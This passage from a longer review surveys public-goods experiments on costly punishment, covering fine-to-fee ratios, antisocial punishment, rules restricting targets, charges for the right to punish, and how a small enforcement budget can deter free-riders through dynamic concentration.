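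Nobody faced all four of these prices, so the rows partly compare different people. Anderson and Putterman also estimated the effect of price, controlling for the target's contribution. For a target who gave two dollars less than the others' average, raising the price from 40 to 90 cents halves the expected punishment, from 0.40 to 0.20 dollars, so spending on that target would barely change.

Some people will pay more to punish than the target loses. When taking $1 from the target cost $1.20, 14 of the 72 people who faced that price still punished someone. When punishment was free, people punished much more than the trend at positive prices would predict. This could matter for an expiring budget, since spending a token from one also costs the punisher nothing.

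According to *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments* (Nikiforakis and Normann, 2005), the price of punishment in Carpenter's experiment rose during the game for some participants and fell for others, and people again bought less punishment at higher prices.

The final round of Nikiforakis and Normann's own experiment, when nobody could gain from reforming a free-rider, supports the same conclusion. Two of 24 players punished someone at a ratio of 1:1, three at 2:1, five at 3:1 and nine at 4:1. The numbers are small, and the groups also differed in how much free-riding there was to punish.

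Anderson and Putterman avoided that complication by giving each person a private, random price. This shows how price affects how much people want to punish, but a designer who sets a fee would normally charge everyone the same. If that fee is high, free-riders may expect less punishment and contribute less, which gives the others more to punish.

### Which ratios sustain cooperation

Nikiforakis and Normann gave everyone in a group the same ratio and used the payoffs of the running example. Of their 120 participants, 24 could not punish, and 24 played at each of the ratios 1:1, 2:1, 3:1 and 4:1. A punishment point always cost one token, so only the fine varied. Groups stayed together for ten rounds. Players never learned who had punished them, and their identifying numbers changed every round, so they couldn't take revenge on whoever had done it.

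In the table, a player's average earnings per round are the 20 tokens they started with, plus what contributions added, minus what they lost to punishment in fees and fines.

| Ratio | Contribution, all rounds | Contribution, rounds 6–10 | Added by contributions | Lost to punishment | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.69 | 1.87 | 2.81 | 0 | 22.81 |
| 1:1 | 8.05 | 6.51 | 4.83 | 2.50 | 22.33 |
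| 2:1 | 11.83 | 11.38 | 7.10 | 3.20 | 23.90 |
| 3:1 | 15.87 | 17.38 | 9.52 | 3.37 | 26.15 |
| 4:1 | 17.03 | 17.93 | 10.22 | 2.13 | 28.09 |

In the first round, players gave between 40% and 63% of their tokens on average, with no significant difference between the ratios. Contributions then fell in the groups without punishment and at 1:1, stayed roughly level at 2:1, and rose at 3:1 and 4:1. In the last two rounds, 79% of players without punishment gave nothing, compared with 40% at 1:1 and 2% at 3:1. Three quarters of players at 4:1 gave everything.

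Deterrence is much harder at a low ratio. Making free-riding unprofitable takes 13 points at 1:1, as worked out earlier, but only four at 4:1.

Yet players spent the most on punishment where it was least effective, buying 300 points in total at 1:1, 256 at 2:1, 202 at 3:1 and only 102 at 4:1. This doesn't contradict Anderson and Putterman's result, because at 1:1 there was far more free-riding left to punish. But a designer can't assume that making punishment less cost-effective will reduce the damage, since groups at 1:1 lost more to punishment than groups at 4:1, even though each point at 4:1 did four times as much harm to its target.

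Groups earned slightly less at 1:1 than without punishment and slightly more at 2:1, but only the gains at 3:1 and 4:1 were statistically significant. Punishment lowered earnings at first, before contributions had risen. The 4:1 groups were ahead of those without punishment in cumulative earnings from round four, the 3:1 groups from round seven, and the 2:1 groups only in the last two rounds, while the 1:1 groups never caught up.

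A poor ratio makes cooperation less likely, but some groups still cooperate. The six groups at each ratio differed widely. Two groups at 1:1 contributed more than 14 tokens on average, while another contributed about 2. At 2:1, group averages ranged from 5.3 to 19.3. One group at each of these ratios earned less than the 20 tokens a round that its members would have had if none had contributed or punished.

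Earlier experiments fit this pattern. Nikiforakis and Normann point out that Sefton, Shupp and Walker found no significant effect of punishment at 1:1, whereas Fehr and Gächter found a clear increase in cooperation at 3:1. Yamagishi reported the same contrast in 1986: contributions rose towards 100% at 3:1 and declined at 1:1.

### Is it the fee, the fine or the ratio?

Because Nikiforakis and Normann kept the fee at one token, their experiment can't show whether cooperation depends on the size of the fine or on what it costs to impose. Egas and Riedl (2008) varied both in *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation*, with an unusually large pool of participants. Cooperation lasted only when the fee was low and the fine was high.

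Egas and Riedl conclude that the ratio largely determines how much people punish, and they attribute its effect on cooperation to how much free-riding goes unpunished. The earlier model of v, the most a punisher would give up to take one token from a target, shows how this could work. Suppose v rises by 0.05 for every token by which the target gave less than the punisher. At 4:1, taking a token costs a quarter of a token, so a player who gave 20 punishes only those who gave less than 15. At 2:1, the player punishes only those who gave less than 10, and at 1:1, nobody.

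As long as some players keep giving 20, others can safely give 15 at 4:1, 10 at 2:1 and nothing at 1:1. If the full contributors then cut back too, the standard falls and even smaller contributions go unpunished. Cooperation can then break down even though nobody has become more tolerant of free-riding. This invented example shows why a moderate rise in the price of punishment could reduce cooperation more than the fall in punishment alone suggests.

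Egas and Riedl also found that earnings were lowest in the one condition where cooperation survived, because punishment destroyed more earnings than the extra cooperation added. Nikiforakis and Normann instead found that earnings were highest at the most favourable ratio.

### What a 50:1 fine did

*Public goods with high-powered punishment* (Burnham, 2014) tested a much stronger sanction, with the same 50:1 ratio as the fining beam in Clean Up. The 96 students played six rounds of the running example in groups of four and never met the same person twice. Each could assign up to ten points to each other player. A point cost the punisher one token and the target 50, which is more than four times what a lone free-rider gains. Because players could lose far more than they earned, most started with an extra 2,000 tokens, worth $20, and the rest with an extra 1,500.

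| Round | Average contribution | Points received by players who gave 20 | Points received by players who gave 10 or less | Tokens lost to punishment per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.05 | 0.51 | 2.45 | 74.9 |
| 2 | 16.04 | 0.58 | 4.05 | 91.4 |
| 3 | 18.02 | 1.53 | 3.71 | 98.8 |
| 4 | 18.42 | 1.13 | 7.50 | 116.9 |
| 5 | 19.21 | 1.14 | 10.50 | 108.9 |
| 6 | 19.29 | 2.30 | 10.00 | 152.5 |

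Under the sanction, the share of players giving everything rose from 45% to 88%, and by the last round only two of the 96 gave half or less. But over the six rounds the average player lost 643 tokens to punishment and gained only 63 from the pot. Including the 120 tokens each player received to contribute or keep, average earnings were −460. Burnham had no comparison group without punishment, but average earnings in such a group could not have fallen below 120, the amount everyone would have earned if nobody had contributed.

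Burnham describes punishment as low because it stayed below 10% of the maximum and 71.5% of the recorded amounts were zero. But at this ratio the maximum is a loss of 1,500 tokens a round, and even a tenth of that is far more than cooperation can produce, since raising everyone's contribution from nothing to 20 adds only 12 tokens to each player's earnings.

Cooperation survived because free-riders still fared much worse than contributors. In the last round, fines took an average of 115 tokens from players who had given everything, almost ten times the gain from full cooperation, but they took 500 from the two who had given 10 or less. Each player's incentive depends on the difference between these losses, so punishment can give everyone a strong reason to contribute even when the group's total losses far exceed what contributions bring in.

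The fee did little to restrain punishers. The average player spent about two tokens a round, worth two cents, on punishing others, and the targets bore about 98% of the total loss.

Burnham stresses that low contributors received more punishment in every round, which is true per person. But full contributors received about a sixth of all punishment in the first round, two thirds in the last, and 42% overall, based on multiplying the number of players at each contribution level by the average points they received. All punishment of full contributors was antisocial, since no punisher could have contributed more than the maximum of 20. Their share rose partly because of the shortage of free-riders, but the average full contributor also received more than four times as many punishment points in the last round as in the first.

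Average earnings differed widely across the four sessions. Calculated from the contributions and punishment in each, they were about −1,290 tokens in the first session, −500 in the second, −35 in the third and −15 in the fourth. The first session, with 24 students, accounts for about 70% of the total deficit. The direction of the result was the same in every session, but the overall average of −460 tokens does not reliably predict what another group would lose.

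### When cheaper punishment pays

As Engelmann and Nikiforakis point out, the threat of peer punishment raises cooperation, but its overall effect on earnings is less clear because punishing is costly. In the running example, raising everyone's contribution by D tokens adds 0.6D to each player's earnings. At a ratio of r:1, each punishment point destroys 1 + r tokens. If players buy an average of x points each per round, the group is better off with punishment than without it when

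0.6D > (1 + r)x

D can't exceed 20, so x has to stay below 6 at 1:1, below 3 at 3:1 and below about 0.24 at 50:1, which is slightly less than one point per round for a whole group of four. Burnham's players bought about 2.1 points each, about nine times the 50:1 limit. Nikiforakis and Normann's players bought 0.43 each at 4:1, well within the limit for that ratio.

The ratio affects both sides of the inequality. A higher ratio makes each punishment point more destructive, but it can also raise contributions and leave less free-riding to punish. In Nikiforakis and Normann's experiment, raising the ratio from 3:1 to 4:1 halved the number of points that players bought, so total fines fell even though each point carried a larger fine. Nobody has established at what ratio between 4:1 and 50:1 this stops happening. Burnham suggests testing a range of high ratios.

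In Anderson and Putterman's experiment, cheaper punishment raised contributions only slightly. Groups contributed an average of $6.76 out of $10 when the price of punishing ranged from nothing to 30 cents, compared with $6.34 when it ranged from 30 to 70 cents. The extra contributions were worth 34 cents to each person, but punishment reduced average earnings by $4.05 at the lower prices and by $1.10 at the higher ones. People therefore earned an average of $11.36 when punishment was cheap and $13.97 when it was expensive. Based on this experiment alone, a designer would choose the higher fee, but based on Nikiforakis and Normann's alone, the strongest fine available.

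One likely reason for the disagreement is that Nikiforakis and Normann kept the same people together for ten rounds. A player who paid to reform a free-rider benefited from that person's later contributions, and punishment fell by more than half between the first five rounds and the last five at every ratio. Anderson and Putterman moved people to new groups every round and stopped after five. Their participants contributed about 70% at the start whatever the price, so cheaper punishment could not raise contributions as much. Burnham also changed the groups every round, and punishment kept growing even as free-riding disappeared.

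Nikiforakis and Normann's players could not identify their punishers. In a separate experiment, Nikiforakis let players punish their punishers. Cooperation fell significantly, and groups earned less than they would have without any punishment. A ratio that works when punishers are anonymous may therefore fail when targets can retaliate.

The ratio also doesn't show the smallest fine a player can impose. If players can buy only whole points at 50:1, someone who wants to take 13 tokens from a free-rider has to take 50. Burnham suggests allowing fractions of a point. If a player could spend a quarter of a token to take away 12.5, the ratio would stay the same and one purchase would still slightly exceed the gain from free-riding, but the group would lose about 13 tokens instead of 51. People might buy more of these smaller punishments, though.

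### Do longer games change the balance?

Punishment costs the most early on, so short experiments may understate its value. In rounds six to ten, Nikiforakis and Normann's groups earned more with punishment than without it at every ratio. At 1:1, they earned 22.74 tokens a round with punishment and 21.12 without it. Nikiforakis and Normann argue that if these later rounds represent stable behaviour, punishment would raise total earnings in any sufficiently long game. At 1:1, the groups with punishment were 4.8 tokens per player behind those without it after ten rounds. If they had kept their later advantage of 1.6 tokens a round, they would have caught up in about three more rounds.

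This is more convincing for high ratios than for low ones. At 3:1 and 4:1, contributions were still rising, apart from a drop in the final round. At 1:1 they were falling, so the later advantage might not have lasted. The groups without punishment had almost stopped cooperating, so they could not fall much further behind.

Burnham also warns that the loss of earnings may depend heavily on the game lasting only six rounds. But more rounds would help only if people punished far less. In round six, contributions added 11.6 tokens per player and punishment took away 152.5, so each further round like it would deepen the loss. Players who stayed together might learn to punish less once everyone was contributing, but Burnham's participants met new people every round.

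Long games could also make early punishment more expensive. In most of these experiments, players get 20 new tokens each round, regardless of earlier losses. If losses carried over and reduced what players could contribute later, a fine would cost the group both the tokens it destroys and what those tokens would have earned in the pot.

The habit of punishing can take a long time to form. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Baum and Richerson (2025) ran chains of ten-student groups. Each group played ten rounds and then left written advice for the next. In each round, a student could contribute up to 50 cents to a fund that the researchers doubled and shared equally. A student could also pay a fixed fee to fine everyone who gave less than a chosen amount. Each punisher's fine was 10 cents, and a lone free-rider gained 40 cents, so it took at least four punishers to cancel the gain.

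In this design, the ratio of fine to fee rose with the number of free-riders. A student who paid 5 cents took a total of 10 cents from free-riders if there was one and 30 if there were three. If everyone contributed, a student who paid the fee took nothing.

Baum and Richerson found that the number of students who punished depended strongly on the fee for punishing. When punishing was free, it was common from the second group onwards. In one chain with a 1-cent fee, punishment died out by generation 4, then recovered and settled at an average of five punishers out of ten, which was enough to make free-riding unprofitable. If the experiment had ended at generation 4, researchers might have concluded that even a 1-cent fee was too high for punishment to survive.

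## Does a higher price remove antisocial punishment or thin out all punishment alike?

People punish less when punishing costs more, but a higher price curbs antisocial punishment in particular only if punishment of contributors falls faster than punishment of free-riders. That seems to depend on why people punish contributors and when they have to pay. Rules about whom people may punish have worked more reliably, though only in experiments where a computer kept a perfect record of everyone's contributions. All of this evidence concerns people rather than learning agents.

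### The same price, very different targets

Herrmann and colleagues ran the experiment behind the running example with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Antisocial punishment varied greatly between cities, from very little in Boston to the most in Muscat, while punishment of free-riders differed only slightly.

Cities with more antisocial punishment cooperated less. Average contributions ranged from 29% to 90% of the tokens across cities. Fines on low contributors also did less good where antisocial punishment was common. A city's level of antisocial punishment had a correlation of −0.87 with how much its low contributors gave after each punishment point. One likely reason is that people gain little by contributing more if contributors get fined too.

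The price was the same everywhere, so it can't explain these differences. Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. A higher fee may therefore improve targeting in some cities, as it did for group A in the earlier example, and worsen it in others, as it did for group B. A designer who tested a fee only in Boston would learn little about its effect in Muscat.

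Antisocial punishment was partly revenge. Across all cities combined, players dealt more of it after being punished in the previous round. The effect was clear in seven individual cities and weaker in two more. Players never learned who had punished them, but a free-rider would naturally suspect the high contributors.

### When punishing can't put the punisher ahead

Some people may punish cooperators to get ahead of them in earnings. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, compared games in which punishing could change the earnings gap between punisher and target with games in which it could not. When punishing could change the gap, cooperators punished defectors almost exclusively, but defectors also imposed considerable "spiteful" punishment on cooperators. This spiteful punishment vanished when punishing could not change the gap, while cooperators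 spent even more on punishing.

Punishing leaves the difference in earnings between punisher and target unchanged when the fee equals the fine. At a fine-to-fee ratio of 1:1, each loses one token. At 3:1, the punisher loses one token and the target loses three, so the punisher gains two tokens relative to the target.

The earlier model assumed that a punisher puts a fixed value, v, on each token taken from the target. At a ratio of r:1, such a player punishes when vr > 1. Suppose a spiteful player instead puts a value s on each token by which they move ahead of the target. That player punishes when

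s(r − 1) > 1

If v and s are both 0.6, both players punish at 3:1. At 2:1, the first player still punishes because 0.6 × 2 is more than 1, but the spiteful player stops because 0.6 × 1 is less than 1. At 1:1, the spiteful player gains nothing from punishing, however large s is, while the first player still punishes if v is above 1. If this kind of spite is the main source of antisocial punishment, raising the price should reduce it.

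A 1:1 ratio makes deterrence difficult. In Nikiforakis and Normann's experiment, cooperation faded at 1:1 even though players bought more punishment points than at any other ratio. The extra spending by Falk and colleagues' cooperators doesn't guarantee larger fines, because taking the same amount from a free-rider requires three times as much spending at 1:1 as at 3:1.

The other problem is that people who punish the right targets may also care about differences in earnings. In one of Claessens and colleagues' games, a theft left the victim with 50 pence and the thief with 70. The victim could pay 10 pence to take 30 from the thief, which left both with 40. At 1:1, the same payment would have left them with 40 and 60, still 20 pence apart, so somebody who punishes only to make earnings more equal would have no reason to pay.

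Such people may be common. Claessens and colleagues checked whether each participant's twelve decisions exactly matched a particular motive. Of the 2,010 participants, 265 punished only when doing so made earnings more equal or kept the punisher from falling behind. Only 50 fitted revenge, deterrence or norm enforcement, the three motives that respond to the theft itself. Six fitted a motive of getting ahead of others, and nobody punished only people who had done no harm. If these numbers are a good guide, a ratio of 1:1 would remove far more punishment of thieves than spiteful punishment. But about 40% of participants fitted no motive exactly, and some of these punished every thief in every game.

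Falk and colleagues argue instead that the main motive is retaliation, a wish to harm people who have acted unfairly, because their cooperators kept punishing defectors even when this could not reduce inequality. Claessens and colleagues can't settle the question, because theft made the two players' earnings equal in their only game at 1:1. A person who cares only about equality would not have punished the thief in that game at any price.

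That game does directly test how the price affects misdirected punishment. In two games, the participant started with 70 pence and the other player with 30, and punishing cost 10 pence. The fine was 30 pence in one game and 10 in the other. If people punished innocent players only to get ahead, they should have done so less when the fine was 10, but Claessens and colleagues found no such reduction. So if the smaller fine reduced punishment of thieves at all, the misdirected share would have risen.

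Several features of the design might explain why their result differs from that of Falk and colleagues. The spiteful punishers in the earlier experiment had defected, whereas participants in the theft games never had the chance to steal, so there were no resentful free-riders. Some of the punishment of innocent players may also have been careless. People who reported wanting to punish those who did no harm also tended to report deciding at random (a correlation of 0.58), and random decisions don't depend on the price. Finally, only 62% of participants said they believed their decisions had real consequences for others. The two games differed only in the size of the fine, so anyone who doubted the fine was real had no reason to play them differently.

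*The cost of noise* cites a theoretical argument that low fine-to-fee ratios tend to bring out antisocial rather than prosocial punishment, the opposite of what Falk and colleagues' result suggests. So even for people, it is unsettled how the ratio affects who gets punished. The effect probably differs between people who want to get ahead, people who want revenge and people who aren't paying attention.

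### Paying for the right to punish

A designer can also charge for the right to punish instead of for each act. In *An individualistic approach to institution formation in public good games* (Ramalingam, Godoy and colleagues, 2016), fixed groups of four played for 20 rounds. Each player had 20 tokens a round, and each token contributed returned 0.5 tokens to every member. Before contributing, players chose whether to acquire the right to punish that round, and everyone then learned how many had done so. The right was free, cost 1 token or cost 5 tokens, depending on the version. Holders could then punish at 3:1, spending up to 5 tokens on each target.

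The table gives averages per round. The last three columns are totals for the group, which had 80 tokens to contribute.

| Right to punish | Holders per group | Tokens each holder spent on punishing | Group spending on punishing | Group contribution | Group earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has it | 0 | – | 0 | 31.0 | 111.0 |
| Everyone has it automatically | 4 | 1.74 | 6.96 | 60.0 | 112.2 |
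| Optional, free | 2.41 | 2.16 | 4.93 | 60.6 | 120.9 |
| Optional, costs 1 | 1.60 | 3.26 | 5.35 | 43.9 | 100.9 |
| Optional, costs 5 | 0.36 | 5.55 | 2.42 | 40.1 | 108.2 |

When players could choose for free whether to have the right to punish, contributions were about the same as when everyone had it, although on average only 60% of members could punish. Charging one token for the right, a twentieth of what players received each round, cut contributions by more than a quarter, so that they were no longer significantly higher than in groups without punishment.

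Groups earned 20 tokens a round less when the right to punish cost 1 token than when it was free. Lower contributions account for 16.7 of those tokens, additional punishment for about 1.7, and the charge itself for 1.6.

The charge of 1 token didn't reduce the total amount of punishment, because fewer people held the right to punish but those who did punished more. The charge of 5 roughly halved the total compared with the free version, but the remaining punishment was almost indiscriminate. Players who had contributed less than the average of the others were punished 17% of the time, and everyone else 15% of the time. Low contributors received significantly more punishment than others when the right was free, but not under either charge. By this measure, the larger charge reduced the amount of punishment but not the antisocial share of it.

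The evidence that charging made targeting worse is weaker than this contrast suggests. When Ramalingam and colleagues compared the free version with the 1-token version directly, they found no significant difference in how often or how heavily either low or high contributors were punished. A gap that is significant in one version but not in the other may still be about the same size in both. Ramalingam and colleagues also compared each target with the average of the other three players, not with the punisher, so their figures don't measure antisocial punishment exactly as defined earlier.

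In their data, when the right to punish cost 1 token, players who had received more punishment in one round were more likely to buy the right in the next, whether they had contributed more or less than the others. When the right was free, the punishment players had received made no difference to whether they took it. Players could not identify their punishers, so they could not deliberately aim any revenge at them.

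The timing of the charge could explain this pattern, because players had to pay for the right to punish before they saw anyone's contribution. Suppose one player wants to punish free-riders, and punishing one is worth 2 tokens to them after subtracting what the punishment itself costs. If there is a free-rider in 40% of rounds, the right to punish is worth 0.8 tokens per round to this player on average. A second player is still angry about last round's fine and wants to punish someone, no matter who. This player always has a target, so the right is worth 1.2 tokens in every round. When the right is free, both players take it. When it costs 1 token, only the second player buys it, even though the first values punishing more when there is a free-rider.

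An ordinary fee per act avoids this problem because players pay it after seeing what others contributed. An entry charge also favours heavy punishers, who can spread it over many acts, and drives out players who would punish only occasionally. A cap per person has the opposite effect, since it restricts the heaviest punishers most.

The charge can also create a new reason to punish. Ramalingam and colleagues extend Fehr and Schmidt's model, in which people dislike earning less than others. A player who contributes 10 tokens and pays 1 for the right to punish ends up one token behind a non-buyer who also contributed 10, and may punish that player to close the gap. A buyer falls behind any non-buyer whose contribution exceeded the buyer's by less than the charge. With whole tokens and a charge of 1, this covers only players who contributed the same amount or less. With a charge of 5, it also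 covers players who contributed up to 4 tokens more. The model can therefore explain some punishment of players who contributed more than the buyer at the higher charge but none at the lower one, where revenge seems the more likely cause.

Ramalingam and colleagues also suggest that people may take punishment more personally when they know the punisher paid for the right to punish, though their data can't test this. If so, the charge would provoke revenge as well as select for people who want it.

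The fall in the number of punishers matters too. On average over the game, 77% of groups had at least two holders of the right to punish when it was free, compared with 31% when it cost 1 token, and groups with more holders contributed more. But even among groups with the same number of holders, contributions were lower when the right cost 1 token, so having fewer punishers doesn't seem to explain the whole difference.

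### Better and worse aim at the same price

Who gets punished can change a great deal while the price of punishment stays the same. In *The cost of noise*, 320 people from 41 countries played in groups of four that changed every round, and everyone could see what the others had contributed. In the control version, each unit spent on punishment took exactly three units from the target. In the noisiest version, it took a random amount between zero and six, still averaging three.

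Average spending on antisocial punishment more than doubled, from 0.42 to 0.93 units, while spending on other punishment rose only from 1.53 to 1.87. The antisocial share of spending therefore grew from 22% to 33%, although the average price did not change. Players also became less likely to punish the worst free-riders, those who had given at least 8 units less than the punisher out of the 10 they had.

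As a result, players in the noisiest version earned an average of 5.6 units a round, compared with the 10 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. The experiment wasn't designed to find out why noise had this effect, but the paper suggests that fines of unpredictable size feel unfair and trigger spite, and that people stop seeing punishment as a response to what they did. If so, a designer who limits punishment by making fines fail at random could reduce the average fine but make punishment less well targeted.

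Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, found a change in the other direction. They worked with students in Valencia because earlier experiments had found a lot of antisocial punishment in southern Europe. One version was an ordinary public goods game, and in the other, the lowest contribution in the group determined what everyone got back. The instructions for the two versions differed in only one line.

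Suppose three players each contribute all 50 of their units. If the fourth does the same, they end up with 100 units in either game. If they contribute only 10, they end up with 120 in the ordinary game but 60 in the other. A low contributor in the other game therefore harms the group without gaining anything, and may have expected the others to give little.

Antisocial punishment was common in the ordinary game and rare in the version where the lowest contribution counted. In that version, students punished less in total, low contributors didn't retaliate, and punishment produced large gains for the group. Fatas and Mateu had thought the opposite might happen, because low contributors who hadn't profited from anyone might resent their fines more. Students in both versions came from the same city, so antisocial punishment is not a fixed habit that people from some places bring to every game.

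Fear of retaliation can also restrain people. In money-burning games, people can destroy one another's money, but nobody contributes, so there are no free riders to punish. Ramalingam and colleagues cite an experiment by Abbink and Herrmann in which fear of retaliation reduced money burning in groups of four. They also cite one by Bolle, Tan and Zizzo in which pairs of players who could steal from each other often ended up in costly vendettas.

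### Rules about whom people may punish

A designer can forbid punishment of contributors instead of relying on a price. Ertan and colleagues let 40 groups of four vote on such rules, with 160 votes in total. Players had 10 experimental dollars a round and could punish at 4:1. In 102 votes, groups allowed punishment of below-average contributors, and in four of these they also allowed punishment of exactly average contributors. In 56 votes they banned all punishment, and in two they allowed punishment only of exactly average contributors.

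Some individuals did want to punish high contributors, and they cast 111 of the 640 votes on that question. Low contributors were more likely than others to vote this way, but those in favor were never a majority in any group. Voting therefore stopped all of them, whereas a fee would have stopped only those unwilling to pay it.

Twenty of the groups first played three rounds in which members could punish anyone. In those rounds, 28% of punishments targeted people who had contributed more than average, and 11% targeted people who had contributed everything. The table compares these rounds with the first three rounds after groups in the same version voted to allow punishment of low contributors only. The first two rows show how a player's earnings would change if they contributed one dollar less.

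| | Anyone can be a target | Only low contributors can |
|---|---|---|
| Below-average contributor gives $1 less | −$0.29 | −$0.62 |
| Above-average contributor gives $1 less | +$0.98 | +$0.60 |

A player who kept a dollar gained 60 cents before punishment. When players could punish anyone, an above-average contributor also avoided an estimated 38 cents in fines by giving a dollar less, so punishment made contributing less attractive to these players. The restriction on targets removed those fines. Under the restriction, fines on low contributors also rose from 89 cents to $1.22 for each dollar they fell short. The estimates for unrestricted punishment are uncertain because they lose statistical significance under another estimation method.

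Restricting punishment to low contributors had a clearer effect on who earned more. Ertan and colleagues compared pairs of group members who had contributed different amounts. Under unrestricted punishment, the lower contributor earned more in 72% of pairs. In the first three rounds after groups chose to punish only low contributors, this fell to 35%. Groups also contributed and earned more under this rule than under unrestricted punishment. Without any punishment, groups contributed less than under unrestricted punishment but earned at least as much.

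Part of the improvement may be due to experience, because all 17 groups that tried both unrestricted punishment and the rule started with unrestricted punishment. The groups that chose the rule may also have differed from those that didn't. However, 14 of the 17 contributed more under the rule than they had under unrestricted punishment.

A rule that lets players punish only those who contribute less than the group average still permits some antisocial punishment, as Herrmann and colleagues define it. If four players contribute 0, 4, 10 and 10, the average is 6, so the player who gave nothing may fine the one who gave 4. Große (2011), in *Experiments on the Fragility of Cooperation and Mechanisms to Overcome this Problem*, tested a stricter rule under which players could punish only people who had contributed less than they themselves had, so a player who contributed nothing couldn't punish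 anyone.

In Große's experiment, 96 students in groups of 12 played for 30 rounds, choosing in each round between a community with punishment and one without. Members of the community with punishment received 20 extra tokens, which they could save or spend on punishing others at a 3:1 ratio, much like the language models studied by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. Große compared the results with an earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, which had the same design but no rule about targets. In that earlier experiment, about a third of all acts of punishment were antisocial, and five of the 96 participants assigned 65% of the antisocial punishment tokens. A cap on how much each person could punish might therefore have prevented much of the antisocial punishment too.

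Antisocial punishment necessarily disappeared, because the rule made it impossible, but other punishment was also lower. Players with the rule spent less on punishment than Gürerk and colleagues' players, even after Große subtracted all antisocial punishment from the latter's spending. This is probably because the rule broke chains of revenge. Without the rule, players who were punished in one round were more likely to punish in the next, a link that was absent with the rule.

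Große also counted how people changed their contributions after being punished. People who had contributed at least the average made up 263 of the 357 cases without the rule but only 26 of the 167 with it, and in those 26 the target had still given less than the punisher. More cases involved below-average contributors with the rule (141, compared with 94), perhaps because more people joined the community with punishment. The rule therefore redirected punishment as well as reducing it. Each punishment point raised the target's next contribution by an estimated 0.43 tokens with the rule, compared with 0.19 without it.

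Contributions in the community with punishment rose to nearly 100% in both experiments, so the rule did not significantly increase cooperation, but it did reduce the earnings people lost while establishing it. Without the rule, average earnings there started well below what people would have had if nobody had contributed, whereas with the rule they never fell below that level. Große did not randomly assign people to play with or without the rule, which weakens the comparison.

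People didn't foresee the benefit. In the first round, 66 of the 96 participants chose the community without punishment, the same number as in the earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. Fear of undeserved fines was therefore probably not the main reason people avoided punishment at first. Once they had seen how much others earned, they moved to the community with punishment faster than participants in the earlier experiment had.

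### A rule needs to know who contributed

In both experiments, the computer knew exactly what everybody had contributed. A rule about targets depends on the accuracy of such records, and the same error rate misdirects a larger share of fines as cooperation improves. Suppose the records wrongly list one in ten contributors as free-riders and one in ten free-riders as contributors, and everyone listed as a free-rider receives one fine. If half of the people are free-riders, 10% of the fines go to contributors. If only one in ten is a free-rider, the records wrongly list 9% of all people as free-riders and correctly list another 9%, so half of the fines go to contributors.

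The designer needs no records to charge a price, because it is the same for every target. But the punishers still have to know who contributed, and a price reduces their mistakes only by discouraging those who know they are unsure. The choice between a rule and a price therefore depends partly on who is better informed. If the designer's records are more accurate than what the punishers can see, a rule prevents mistaken punishments as well as punishments driven by grudges. But if the punishers know more, for example because they watched someone take more than their share when no record was kept, a rule may stop them from punishing a real free-rider.

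A rule also has to define contribution in advance, and Große's definition is relative. If three players contribute nothing and the fourth contributes a single token, nobody may punish the fourth, and if all four contribute nothing, nobody may punish anyone. A player who contributes all 20 tokens may punish someone who contributed 19, and the rule doesn't specify how heavily.

The price of punishing still matters when a rule determines who is punished. In the experiment by Baum and Richerson, fines fell on everyone below a chosen contribution, so nobody could single out a high contributor while sparing those who gave less. Contributions stayed high when punishing cost 1 cent, dipped and recovered when it cost 2, and fell to a fairly low level after nine generations when it cost 5.

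Among learning agents, Tang and colleagues' trained predictor comes closest to a rule about who gets punished. Cooperation fell sharply when they replaced it with a random network, even though the fee and the fine stayed the same.

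## Can a small punishment budget deter many free-riders?

A punishment budget may be too small to fine every free-rider, even when the punisher fines only free-riders. Its effect then depends on how many agents free-ride at once and whether they know whom the punisher will fine first. Research on this comes mainly from economics and crime policy and concerns people or idealised agents rather than machines.

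### One budget, two outcomes

Suppose ten agents each gain 12 by free-riding, as in the running example. A single enforcer can impose two fines of 30 per round on randomly chosen free-riders.

| Free-riders | Chance of a fine | Expected fine | Gain after expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 33% | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 40% | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | 50% | 15 | −3 |
| 1 or 2 | 100% | 30 | −18 |

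When all ten agents free-ride, the expected fine is only half the gain, so none has a reason to stop. When all ten contribute, the first to free-ride loses 30 for certain. An agent does better by free-riding if at least five others do, and by contributing if at most three others free-ride. The group can therefore settle into everyone free-riding or everyone contributing under the same budget.

The bad state also involves more punishment, because the enforcer imposes two fines every round without changing anything, but none when everyone contributes. With random targets, it would need five fines a round to end universal free-riding, because the expected fine would then be 5 × 30 / 10 = 15. Once everyone had switched, two would again be enough to keep them contributing. Mark Kleiman, a crime-policy researcher, argues in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a post on the law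 blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that a greater capacity to punish can lead to less actual punishment and that a temporary increase in capacity can have a lasting effect.

Something similar can happen when the severity of each penalty changes instead of the number of penalties. In *When Brute Force Fails*, Kleiman (2005) expects total punishment to be low when penalties are very lenient or very severe, and highest in between. Losses to punishment in Nikiforakis and Normann's experiment followed this pattern and peaked at 3:1, although players also chose how much to punish.

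### Dynamic concentration

In *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), Kleiman and Beau Kilmer describe dynamic concentration, a way to reach the good state without a larger budget. The enforcer focuses on a few offenders until they comply, then turns to the next few.

In the example, the enforcer numbers the agents from 1 to 10 and announces that it will always fine the two free-riders with the lowest numbers. Agents 1 and 2 would certainly lose 30 by free-riding, so they contribute whatever the others do. That leaves both fines for agents 3 and 4, who contribute for the same reason, and so on down the list. After five steps of this reasoning, everyone contributes and the enforcer fines nobody.

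Kleiman's post on The Volokh Conspiracy explains the idea with two people, Al and Bob. Obeying a rule costs each of them $10, the penalty for breaking it is $15, and the enforcer can punish only one of them per round. Al decides first. If he breaks the rule, Bob expects to lose only $7.50 by breaking it too, which is less than the $10 cost of obeying, so both break it. If the enforcer announces that it will punish Al whenever both break the rule, Al obeys. Bob would then be the only target, so he obeys as well.

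The argument assumes that both men care only about money, know the rules and can predict each other's choices. The enforcer also has to detect every violation and keep its word. Kleiman and Kilmer tested the idea with game theory and simulations. They found that concentrated sanctions could tip a group into obeying the rules with less punishment than random or "equal opportunity" enforcement, especially when warnings came first.

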